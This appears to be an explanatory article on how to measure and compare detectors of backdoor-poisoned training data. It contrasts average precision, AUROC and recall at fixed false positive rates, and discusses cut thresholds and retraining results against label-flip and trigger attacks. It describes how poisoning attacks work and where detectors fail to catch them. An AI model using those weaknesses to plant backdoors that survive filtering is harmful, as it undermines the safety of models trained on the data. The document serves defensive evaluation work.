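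A paper can report AP and the details needed to interpret it in one sentence, such as "AP was 0.93 for 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, ranked from most to least suspicious and calculated step-wise". A paper that tests several poisoning rates should give these details for each one, because an average over tests with different chance levels is hard to interpret. Researchers can also publish the scores and true labels so that others can calculate AP for whichever class they need.

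## Is AUROC a safer summary than average precision?

AUROC avoids the two problems that make an average precision of 0.93 hard to interpret. It does not depend on the poisoning rate, and it has the same value whether poisoned or clean images are the positives, if the experimenter also reverses the list. But it gives every part of the list equal weight, even though a defender deletes only the images at the top.

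### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses the same cuts as the precision-recall curve, but plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate. The curve goes up when the cut passes a poisoned sample and right when it passes a clean one. A perfect ranking produces a curve that goes straight up and then straight across, so the area under it (AUROC) is 1. A random ranking produces a curve that roughly follows the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

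AUROC is the area under this curve. Each clean sample adds a thin column whose height is the share of poisoned samples ranked above it, so the area is the share of poisoned-clean pairs in which the poisoned sample ranks higher. Davis and Goadrich note that this is the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

If $c_i$ clean samples rank above the $i$-th poisoned one, and the dataset has $n$ poisoned and $m$ clean samples, then

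$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

In the ten-sample example, the poisoned samples at ranks 1, 3 and 6 have zero, one and three clean samples above them. Four of the 21 pairs of one poisoned and one clean sample are therefore in the wrong order, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

A detector that flags 95% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones has an AUROC of 0.95 at every poisoning rate, counting tied pairs as half right, but its AP for poisoned images falls sharply as poison gets rarer. AUROC is also the same whether the ranking is used to find poisoned images from one end or clean images from the other. For example, a detector that puts half of the clean images at the clean end and orders all the other images at random has an AUROC of 0.75 in both cases.

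Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) use simulations and a case study in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* to argue that the ROC curve is robust to class imbalance and that its critics misinterpret how it differs from the precision-recall curve. This robustness makes AUROC useful for comparing tests with different amounts of poison, though AUROC can still change if the amount of poison affects the detector's scores.

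### Two detectors and 100 poisoned samples

Suppose two detectors rank the same 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. Detector A ranks 400 clean samples first and then all the poisoned ones. Detector B ranks 90 poisoned samples at the top and the other 10 after 5,000 clean samples.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the poisoned samples | 401 to 500 | 1 to 90, and 5,091 to 5,100 |
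| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| AP | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Poisoned samples in the top 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Poisoned samples in the top 400 | 0 | 90 |
| Poisoned samples in the top 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Poisoned samples in the top 5,100 | 100 | 100 |

A defender who can delete only 100 samples gets no benefit from detector A, although it has the higher AUROC. If the defender will accept losing at most 1% of the clean samples, only the leftmost 1% of the ROC plot matters, because cutoffs further right delete more clean samples than that. That part of the plot can add at most 0.01 to AUROC.

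AP isn't always the better guide, though. A defender who can delete 500 samples should prefer detector A, which leaves no poisoned samples, to detector B, which leaves ten, even though A's AP is 0.11 and B's is 0.90.

AUROC and average precision can rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. At any recall, both detectors have found the same number of poisoned samples, so the one with fewer false positives has the lower false positive rate and the higher precision. The curves of detectors A and B cross at 90% recall.

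Davis and Goadrich also give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but its area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.038. The first ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the case for precision-recall curves with simulated classifiers. Two of these have an AUROC of 0.8, but one has good "early retrieval", which means that it ranks more positives near the top. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the score distributions imply roughly these numbers of false positives:

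| Positives found | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 260 |
| 500 | 625 | 1,600 |
| 900 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

The classifier with poor early retrieval is better for someone who has to find 900 of the positives. Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.8, so the score doesn't show which one is better for early retrieval and which is better for finding that many positives.

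Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared five tools for finding microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. On 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome, 111 of them real, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886. But its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054, about half the 0.106 of MiRFinder, whose AUROC was 0.772. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, similarly found that as class imbalance grew, AUROC agreed less with precision near the top of the list.

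### Is rarity a reason to prefer AP?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than AUROC whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall *curve* for imbalanced data but do not say that the area under it is better for comparing models.

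Their first theorem shows that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives. For a finite list, AP has almost the same formula as AUROC:

$$\text{AP} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th poisoned sample. AUROC divides the clean samples above each poisoned one by $m$, the number of clean samples in the dataset. AP divides them by $k_i$, the number of samples flagged at that point, so a false positive near the top counts for more.

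Their second theorem concerns a clean sample ranked directly above a poisoned one. Swapping the two raises AUROC by $1/(nm)$ wherever they are in the list, but according to the theorem, it raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is nearer the top. With 100 poisoned samples among 10,000, making this swap at ranks 1 and 2 raises AP by 0.005 and AUROC by about 0.000001.

The second theorem is not strictly true of AP. Correcting the higher of two mistakes usually raises AP more, but not always. A list with five clean samples, then a poisoned one, a clean one and a poisoned one has an AP of 0.208. Correcting the upper mistake, at ranks 5 and 6, raises AP to 0.225, while correcting the lower one, at ranks 7 and 8, raises it to 0.226. The gain depends on how many poisoned samples rank above the mistake as well as on the mistake's own rank.

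McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on what the ranking is for. They recommend AUROC when it is unknown how much harm each kind of error does, and when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in cancer screening. Finding nearly every case requires a low threshold, so mistakes far down the list matter most. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive, such as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests.

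*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also warns against treating class imbalance as a measure of how much each kind of error matters. It adds that the area under the precision-recall curve is usually lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two measure different things, not because AUROC exaggerates performance.

Deleting poison resembles both of McDermott and colleagues' cases. The defender worries about missing poisoned samples, as in cancer screening, but can delete only a limited number of samples, as when choosing molecules. Their argument for AUROC holds if the defender can keep deleting until nearly all the poison is gone. With a small removal budget, poisoned samples far down the list stay in the training set even if the detector ranks them somewhat higher, so this improvement raises AUROC without removing any more poison.

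AP does not match the task exactly either. Swapping the samples at ranks 1 and 2 can change AP, but a defender who deletes the top 500 samples removes both either way. Only a swap across the cut, such as between ranks 500 and 501, changes which samples remain. AP is still usually better than AUROC for small budgets, because it puts more weight on the part of the list that the defender might delete. It has this advantage because of the small budget rather than the rarity of poison, although the two often go together. If half of a dataset were poisoned, the defender would have to delete at least half of the list to remove all the poison.

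McDermott and colleagues also warn that optimising the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with a higher share of positives. In a simulation, they gave one group 5% positives and the other 1%, then repeatedly corrected whichever ranking mistake most improved the chosen metric. Optimising the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, while optimising AUROC helped both about equally. On real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives and clearer where the shares differed more. If a training set contained two backdoors, one with far fewer poisoned samples, tuning a detector for AP might mostly improve detection of the more common attack, even though the rarer one could work just as well.

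### Confident Learning and the prototype score

Dey and Islam provide a direct comparison of the two metrics on poisoned labels. Both methods used the same frozen DINOv2 features.

| Attack | AUROC, Confident Learning | AUROC, trimmed prototype | AUPRC, Confident Learning | AUPRC, trimmed prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | lower | 0.996 | 0.584 | 0.976 |
| Dog to cat | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.353 | 0.727 |
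| Car to truck | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.480 | 0.789 |
| Cat to dog | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.494 | 0.786 |

Confident Learning has the higher AUROC for dog to cat and car to truck, and the prototype score has the higher AUROC for the other two. The prototype score has the higher AUPRC in all four cases, by at least 0.29.

For dog to cat, an AUROC of 0.959 means that about 2,000 clean images rank above each poisoned one on average. For the prototype score, an AUROC of 0.951 means an average of about 2,400. But a few poisoned images at the bottom of the list can raise this average a lot, so the prototype score can have the worse average and still put more of the poison near the top, as its much higher AUPRC suggests.

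Dey and Islam conclude that AUROC is unreliable even for telling which method is better. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two reversals of 0.008 and 0.002, and it may be fairer to say that AUROC barely distinguishes the methods. Still, a defender who relied on it to choose between them would end up with a much less effective defense. When Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained the model, the two attacks for which Confident Learning had the higher AUROC succeeded more than twice as often after Confident Learning as after the other method.

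### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An experimenter can avoid averaging over the whole list by choosing a low false positive rate in advance and reporting the recall at that rate. This practice became prominent in research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticized earlier papers for reporting accuracy, precision and recall for the training examples but not the false positive rate. That rate was often high, which makes an attack impractical when most examples it might be used on were not in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed measuring recall at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower. They argued that average accuracy cannot show whether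 an attack identifies anyone with confidence. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and their own was ten times more powerful at low false positive rates.

Researchers still report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate alongside AUROC. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell that a language model was trained on Wikipedia articles that another model had rewritten in a lyrical style. When given the original articles, a detector named Recall had an AUROC of 0.558, slightly better than chance. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified none of the articles, while random guessing would have identified about 5%. Another detector, Zlib, had a lower AUROC of 0.521 but identified 8% at the same false positive rate.

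If a defender deletes every sample the detector flags, "recall at a 1% false positive rate" is the share of the poison removed when 1% of the clean samples are deleted too. If the detector's scores stay the same, this figure does not depend on the poisoning rate. It also does not depend on how the detector ranks the samples the defender would keep.

Dey and Islam's results show how much the choice matters. They compared the neighbour score with the untrimmed prototype score, using 1,000 trusted images to set thresholds for false positive rates of about 5% and 2%.

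| Attack and target rate | Recall, neighbour score | Recall, prototype score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, 5% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| Truck to deer, 2% | 75.0% | 98.5% |
| Dog to cat, 5% | 81.9% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat, 2% | 38.8% | 74.4% |

For dog to cat, the neighbour score has a higher AUROC than the prototype score, 0.967 against 0.951, but finds far less of the poison at both rates. The prototype score also wrongly flagged fewer clean images in both tests, so a looser threshold does not explain its higher recall. AUPRC is higher for the prototype score, 0.673 against 0.348.

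Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful than AUROC or average precision when the defender knows roughly how much clean data they can spare. It is less useful when a person has to inspect every flagged image, because when poison is rare, most of those images can be clean even at a low false positive rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason and instead measures recall at a minimum precision, which limits the share of flagged samples that are false positives. This measure suits a defender with limited time for inspection.

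Recall at a very low false positive rate can also be noisy. In a dataset with 5,000 clean images, a rate of 0.1% allows only five false positives, so moving a few clean images in the ranking could change recall considerably. If more than five clean images tie at the maximum neighbour score, no threshold can flag any poison without exceeding the 0.1% rate.

The experimenter should choose the false positive rate before seeing the results. In the example with 10,000 samples, detector B has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, while detector A has zero. At 5%, detector A reaches 100% and detector B still has 90%, so someone who picked the rate afterwards could make either detector look better.

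## Where should the ranked list be cut?

Average precision and AUROC summarise performance over every possible cut in a ranked list, but a defender has to choose one, and a bad cut can give poor results even when the ranking is good. On the truck-to-deer attack, Dey and Islam's untrimmed prototype score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97. But only 61 of the 1,500 poisoned images scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed 96% of them.

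### Thresholds on the score

A fixed threshold needs no trusted data and no guess about the poisoning rate, but the defender has to know what the score's values mean. A neighbour score above 0.5 means that most of an image's neighbours have a different label from it. The prototype score is a difference between two cosine similarities, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag very few images.

Otsu's method chooses the threshold from the scores themselves. It splits the scores into a low group and a high group at each possible threshold, and keeps the threshold that maximises the variance between the groups. Dey and Islam tried both rules on both scores. The numbers of clean images below are calculated from their recall figures.

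| Score and threshold | Truck to deer: flagged | Recall | Clean images flagged | Dog to cat: flagged | Recall | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, 0.5 | 2,981 | 91.3% | 1,610 | 2,728 | 67.7% | 1,710 |
| Neighbour, Otsu | 5,746 | 99.1% | 4,260 | 5,917 | 95.7% | 4,480 |
| Prototype, 0.5 | 61 | 4.1% | 0 | 3 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Prototype, Otsu | 1,405 | 88.3% | 80 | 1,630 | 70.8% | 570 |

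Otsu's method makes the prototype score usable. With the neighbour score, it roughly doubles the number of deletions, which a defender may not want. Dey and Islam recommend the trimmed prototype score, but they used it to delete the same number of samples as the neighbour score does at a threshold of 0.5. Their results therefore don't show how well a defender could set a threshold for the trimmed score directly.

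*GradSentry* (2026), a method for filtering the data used to fine-tune language models, smooths the scores into a density curve and cuts at the lowest point between two expected peaks, one near 0 for clean samples and one near 1 for poisoned ones. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, as can happen with a small or unpoisoned dataset, the method uses a default threshold of 0.7. Rare poison is probably hard to separate this way, because a very small second peak looks much like a clump of unusual clean samples.

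Some scores, such as the loss, may have no good threshold. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* therefore starts with a rough cut and deletes nothing at that stage. The half of the dataset with the lowest losses has a higher poisoning rate than the whole, and further splitting raises the rate more. A model trained on the resulting subset learns the backdoor strongly, and the defender can use that model as a reference to identify poisoned samples in the full dataset.

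### Fixed numbers and assumed poisoning rates

A defender who can spare 1,000 images can delete the top 1,000. This fixes the number of images lost, but it also limits recall to at most 20% if 5,000 images are poisoned. Deleting a fixed share of the dataset limits recall too, and a share that suits one dataset may not suit another. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses an automatic threshold to choose a subset of the data for training. Under the same attack, the share it selected varied significantly across three datasets.

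The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues deletes the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ highest-scoring samples in every class, where $\varepsilon$ is an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. The extra $0.5\,\varepsilon$ leaves room for clean samples that rank above poisoned ones. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. With a bound of 500, the rule deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean. One round of deletion usually left fewer than ten poisoned images, although 57 out of 250 remained in one test.

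A bound that is too low can leave poisoned images in the training set, and one that is too high removes clean images unnecessarily. If the defender assumes 100 poisoned images and one class has 500, the rule can remove at most 150 of them. If the defender assumes 1,000, the rule deletes 15,000 images.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) applies a similar rule to SPECTRE scores. It places the threshold at the $1.5\,\bar\alpha n$-th largest of $n$ scores, where $\bar\alpha$ is an assumed upper bound on the malicious share. The robust estimates behind the scores also use $\bar\alpha$, so a wrong assumption can change the ranking as well as the cut.

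Researchers sometimes report precision at $k$, the share of the top $k$ samples that are poisoned, with $k$ set to the true number of poisoned samples. Precision and recall are then equal, since both divide the number of poisoned samples found by $k$. This is convenient for comparing rankings, but defenders don't know the true number. Dey and Islam compute precision at $k$ only to compare with earlier work on Deep k-NN.

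Cutting the list at the number of poisoned samples would also be a poor rule for a defender who knew that number, because each clean sample above the cut leaves a poisoned one below it. With 500 poisoned images, precision at 500 is 98% whether ten clean images rank above all the poison or ten poisoned images rank at the very bottom and the other 490 at the top. Deleting the next ten images would remove the remaining poison only in the first case.

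*TraceGuard* compares its adaptive cut with an "oracle" cut at the true poisoning rate, which helps show whether the cut or the ranking is at fault. Against one attack on image-text data, the adaptive cut's recall was 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% but 3.38% at 20%. The oracle cut almost eliminated the attack at 20%, so the ranking was good and the adaptive cut was the problem. Against another attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data at each of four poisoning rates below 5% and caught no poison. Deleting 10% at random would have caught about a tenth of it. The adaptive cut can also remove too much. When a third attack poisoned a quarter of the data, TraceGuard caught all the poison but deleted half of the dataset, including a third of the clean examples.

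### One cut or a cut in every class?

The cutting rule can make the same scores look good or bad. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, so its recall was lower when the classes were merged into one list. On dog to cat, Dey and Islam got a recall of 0.233 when they cut 2,728 images from the merged list, and 0.805 when they cut the same number from the affected class.

SPECTRE had ranked that class well, at least at the top. The merged list removed only 356 images from it, but about 350 of them were poisoned.

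However, a defender who doesn't know the affected class can't reach the recall of 0.805. After the attack, about 6,500 images have the label "cat". If the 2,728 deletions removed the same fraction of every class, they would remove about 355 of these images, so recall could not exceed 24%. Dey and Islam attribute the low recall to how they allocated the deletions rather than to SPECTRE. That is fair to SPECTRE's ranking, but its scores are also the reason a defender has to cut every class separately, which requires many more deletions.

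### The price in clean data

Comparing recall at a fixed budget can favour whichever detector suits that budget. Dey and Islam therefore also fix recall at 90% and count how many clean images are removed. They apply one cutoff to the whole dataset for the trimmed prototype score, and delete the same fraction of each class for the three older detectors.

| Method | Clean images lost, truck to deer | Clean images lost, dog to cat |
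|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype score | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reaches 90% |
| Loss of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |

On truck to deer, the prototype score removes 1,419 images in total and SPECTRE removes 10,000, or 20% of every class. Much of the gap comes from the rule of removing the same share of every class. Of the 1,500 poisoned images, 291 have labels other than "deer", so a detector must find at least 1,059 poisoned images among the roughly 6,200 labelled "deer" to reach 90% recall. Under the equal-share rule, it must therefore remove at least 17% of every class. Even with a perfect ranking within each class, this would remove about 7,200 clean images.

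SPECTRE also exceeds the target, removing 1,445 poisoned images (96% recall), apparently because the researchers increased the share in steps. The comparison is still relevant to a defender, whose results depend on the cutting rule as well as the ranking, but it exaggerates how much worse SPECTRE ranks the images.

Dog-to-cat poisoning is harder for every method to detect. SPECTRE reaches only 84.9% recall after deleting half of every class. When given the target class, it removes 82.8% of the poison along with 1,739 clean images. This is roughly competitive with the prototype score, which removes 90% of the poison along with 2,082 clean images.

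Further down the list, removing each poisoned image also means losing more clean ones. With the class known, increasing SPECTRE's cut from 2,728 to 2,981 images raises recall from 80.5% to 82.8%. This removes about 34 more poisoned images and 219 more clean ones, or about six clean images for each poisoned one. Precision over the whole cut is still 42%, which is only about 1.4 clean images for each poisoned one. A defender deciding where to stop should consider the ratio of clean to poisoned images among the next few deletions rather than the average so far.

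Cutting the ranked list at exactly 90% recall requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Without that knowledge, a defender could use the neighbour score's threshold of 0.5, which catches 91.3% of the poisoned samples on truck to deer but 67.7% on dog to cat. On truck to deer, this threshold also removes about 1,610 clean images, compared with 69 for the prototype score at 90% recall.

### Thresholds from trusted clean data

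A defender with some trusted clean images can score them and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them scores above it. This controls the false positive rate but not the recall. Dey and Islam used 1,000 trusted images to aim for a false positive rate of 5% and got rates between 4.1% and 5.2%. When they aimed for 2%, they got rates between 1.5% and 2.0%.

The rule works only if the trusted images resemble the clean images in the dataset. Lin and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of about 5% for RPP with 100 trusted images, but the rate on MNIST was 20.1%. A small trusted set also makes the threshold noisy, because only about five of 100 images lie beyond it.

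Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, first looks for suspicious classes and sets a threshold only in those. It uses 30 trusted images per class. For each inspected image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted images' features that best matches the image's features, then subtracts that average from them. The leftover features of poisoned images in a class should point in a common direction, so SCR estimates the strongest shared shift in each class. It flags a class if its shift exceeds the median class's shift by more than ten times the typical deviation from the median.

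Within a flagged class, an image's suspicion score is how far its leftover features extend along the shared direction. The threshold for class $c$ is

$$\tau_c = \bar s_c + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\hat\sigma_c\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of trusted images in the class, $\bar s_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With 30 images, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

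If clean and trusted images followed the same normal distribution, about 1% of the clean images in a flagged class would exceed this threshold. For one flagged class in CIFAR-10, that is about 50 images, or 0.1% of all clean images. The average false positive rate in the tests was 1.96%, or more than 900 images. This is probably because SCR fits the shared direction to the inspected images, so even clean ones score higher along it than the trusted images do. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for their results when they removed the class screening and applied a threshold in every class.

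| Dataset | Attacks | Average recall | Average false positive rate | False positive rate without class screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 56.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 63.03% |

Recall was almost the same without screening, so the step that finds the class saves about half of the clean data.

### When nothing is poisoned

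Average precision is undefined for an unpoisoned dataset, because there are no poisoned samples whose precision values it could average. AUROC is undefined too, since there are no pairs to compare. The right answer is to delete nothing, so the useful figure is the number of samples a detector deletes. For 50,000 clean images in ten equal classes, the cutting rules give very different numbers:

| Rule | Clean images deleted |
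|---|---|
| The top 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% of every class | 10,000 |
| 1.5 times an assumed 500, in every class | 7,500 |
| Threshold aimed at a 5% false positive rate | about 2,500 |
| SCR, as measured on CIFAR-10 | 0 |

Otsu's method would also delete at least one image, because it splits any set of scores that are not all equal. A fixed threshold deletes nothing only if every clean image scores below it. That seems unlikely for a threshold of 0.5 on the neighbour score, which flagged about 1,600 clean images in each of the attacks above.

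Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the original versions of all three datasets. It flagged none of their 310 classes and removed no images. Any detector should face this test, and SCR did well, but three tidy benchmarks are limited evidence. A class with a large natural subgroup could also have a strong shared shift, and the researchers acknowledge that harmless variation can cause such shifts.

The screening also assumes the attacker targets one class. If an attacker poisoned more than half of the classes, the median class would be poisoned too, and the poisoned classes might not stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

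### Reporting the result of one cut

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report the number of poisoned images found alongside the total number removed. Their detector assumes that someone has already verified a few examples of each kind. On CIFAR-10, it uses two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The suspicion score is a weighted share of poisoned examples among these 22:

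$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples would score 2/22, or 0.09, so an image must be much closer to the 2 poisoned examples than to the clean ones to reach the threshold. The score depends on how many clean examples the defender verified, so a score of 0.5 doesn't reliably mean that an image has an even chance of being poisoned.

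The main tests use clean-label attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen test image without a trigger. The attacks poison 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 250 of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet. The table gives average counts from three of the tests, written as poisoned images removed out of all images removed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope attack | CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching attack | Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope attack |
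|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 500 of 847 | 480 of 897 | 126 of 187 |
| Deep k-NN | 65 of 252 | 39 of 225 | 78 of 220 |
| META-SIFT | 70 of 1,000 | 51 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| EPIC | 448 of 9,243 | 60 of 20,174 | 87 of 40,036 |

Together with the size of the dataset and the number of poisoned images, these two counts give precision, recall and the false positive rate. In the Gradient Matching test, for example, SAGE had 96% recall and 54% precision, and removed 0.8% of the clean images. Reporting the counts also avoids confusion over what "false positive rate" means. Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of removed images that are clean, which was 35% to 51% for SAGE on CIFAR-10. The term usually means the share of clean images that are removed, which was about 1% or less.

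EPIC, which drops isolated examples during training, did worse than random deletion in the Gradient Matching test. It removed 20,174 images and found 60 poisoned ones, whereas deleting the same number at random would have found about 200. META-SIFT did better than chance on CIFAR-10, but it was designed to pick a small clean subset. Han and colleagues instead used it to delete the 1,000 images it ranked as least clean, a fixed number that would have limited precision to 50% even with a perfect ranking.

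SAGE's results depend on which clean examples the defender verifies. In a separate comparison, choosing them at random instead of evenly across the classes raised the number of clean images lost from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

Counts at one cut can't show whether another cut would have been better. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE missed 124 of the 250 poisoned images. If most of them scored just under the 0.5 threshold, lowering it slightly would catch them while flagging few extra clean images. If they were scattered through the rest of the list, any threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag too many clean images. A precision-recall curve with the chosen cut marked on it would distinguish the two cases.

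## Does a better ranking produce a safer model?

A much better ranking usually produces a safer model, but a small difference between two rankings is weak evidence of which model will be safer. To find out, an experimenter has to delete the flagged samples, retrain the model and test the trigger.

### Five detectors with the same removal budget

Dey and Islam used each of five detectors to delete the same number of images, 2,981 for the truck-to-deer attack and 2,728 for dog-to-cat, and retrained their classifier after each deletion. Apart from chance in training, any difference between the models comes from which images each detector removed. All five detectors used the frozen DINOv2 features. One of them, the neighbour margin, is a finer version of the neighbour score. It is an image's average similarity to neighbours with the best competing label minus its average similarity to neighbours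 with its own label.

| Detector | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 0.614 | 91.99% | 8.6% | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
| Neighbour margin | 0.630 | 92.04% | 11.4% | 0.424 | 90.72% | 56.9% |
| Prototype score | 0.968 | 92.34% | 0.4% | 0.673 | 91.74% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype score | 0.976 | 92.31% | 0.2% | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |
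| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 91.48% | 51.3% | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |

Without poison, these rates would be 0.1% for truck to deer and 6.1% for dog to cat, so both prototype scores almost eliminated the first attack but left much of the second. On truck to deer, the five models' clean accuracies were within one percentage point, while attack success ranged from 0.2% to 51.3%.

Dey and Islam also compared the trimmed prototype score with SPECTRE, which deleted a fifth of every class. These figures are means over three training runs, with standard deviations for attack success.

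| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% ± 0.15 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% ± 0.46 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype score | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% ± 0.20 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% ± 0.42 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% ± 0.89 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype score | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% ± 2.51 |

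Both defences worked on the truck-to-deer attack. On the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE deleted almost four times as many images as the other defence, but the attack still succeeded twice as often, and clean accuracy was no higher than without a defence.

### Is detection quality a proxy for protection?

Dey and Islam conclude that detection quality is not a proxy for protection. That is too strong for AUPRC. The five detectors form ten pairs for each attack, and in 16 of the 20 pairs the detector with the higher AUPRC left the lower attack success. On dog to cat, the two detectors with an AUPRC above 0.6 left attack success at about 25%, and the three with an AUPRC below 0.45 left it at 54% or more. (AUROC does deserve their criticism: on dog to cat, it picked the safer model in only two of the nine pairs where it differed.)

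Theory also supports a link between detection and safety. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites a result by Manoj and Blum (2021) that learning robustly from untrusted data is equivalent to effectively detecting and removing the poison. In practice, however, detectors find only some of the poison.

Some of the reversals that Dey and Islam point to could be chance. On dog to cat, the trimmed prototype score had a higher AUPRC than the untrimmed one but left attack success at 25.7% instead of 23.0%. This difference means little because the standard deviation between training runs for the trimmed score was 2.5 points. On both attacks, the neighbour margin had a higher AUPRC than the neighbour score but left attack success about three points higher. The agreement between the two results hints at a real reversal, but Dey and Islam don't report the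 spread between training runs for either detector.

Dey and Islam also varied the number of neighbours used in the neighbour score for the truck-to-deer attack. AUPRC peaked at 200 neighbours, but attack success was lower with 500 (0.3%) than with 200 (0.7%), a difference of four images out of the 1,000 tested. Using more neighbours also made the defence delete more images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of deleting more images, as they acknowledge.

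Confident Learning and the neighbour score had similar AUPRCs, but attack success was much higher after Confident Learning. On truck to deer, its AUPRC was 0.584 and the neighbour score's was 0.614, but attack success was 51.3% after Confident Learning and 8.6% after the neighbour score. On dog to cat, Confident Learning had a very slightly higher AUPRC but left attack success almost 14 points higher. Chance in training is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

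One possible explanation is that AUPRC summarizes the whole ranking, while the model depends on which samples remain after the top-ranked ones are deleted. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 images are poisoned. Ranking A puts 900 poisoned images first and the other 600 at the bottom, which gives an average precision of 0.61. Ranking B spreads all 1,500 evenly through the top 2,500, which gives 0.60. Deleting the top 2,981 images leaves 600 poisoned images with ranking A and none with ranking B.

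Confident Learning may therefore have missed far more poison at the actual cut than its AUPRC suggests. The neighbour score caught 91.3% of the poison there, but Dey and Islam do not give the figure for Confident Learning. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from how many poisoned images were left and how much from which ones.

### How many surviving samples are too many?

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on short recordings of spoken words. The experiments may be older than the date, since the newest work it cites is from 2023. The attacker added a quiet clap to about a tenth of the recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". This poisoned 5,407 of the 85,511 training recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time.

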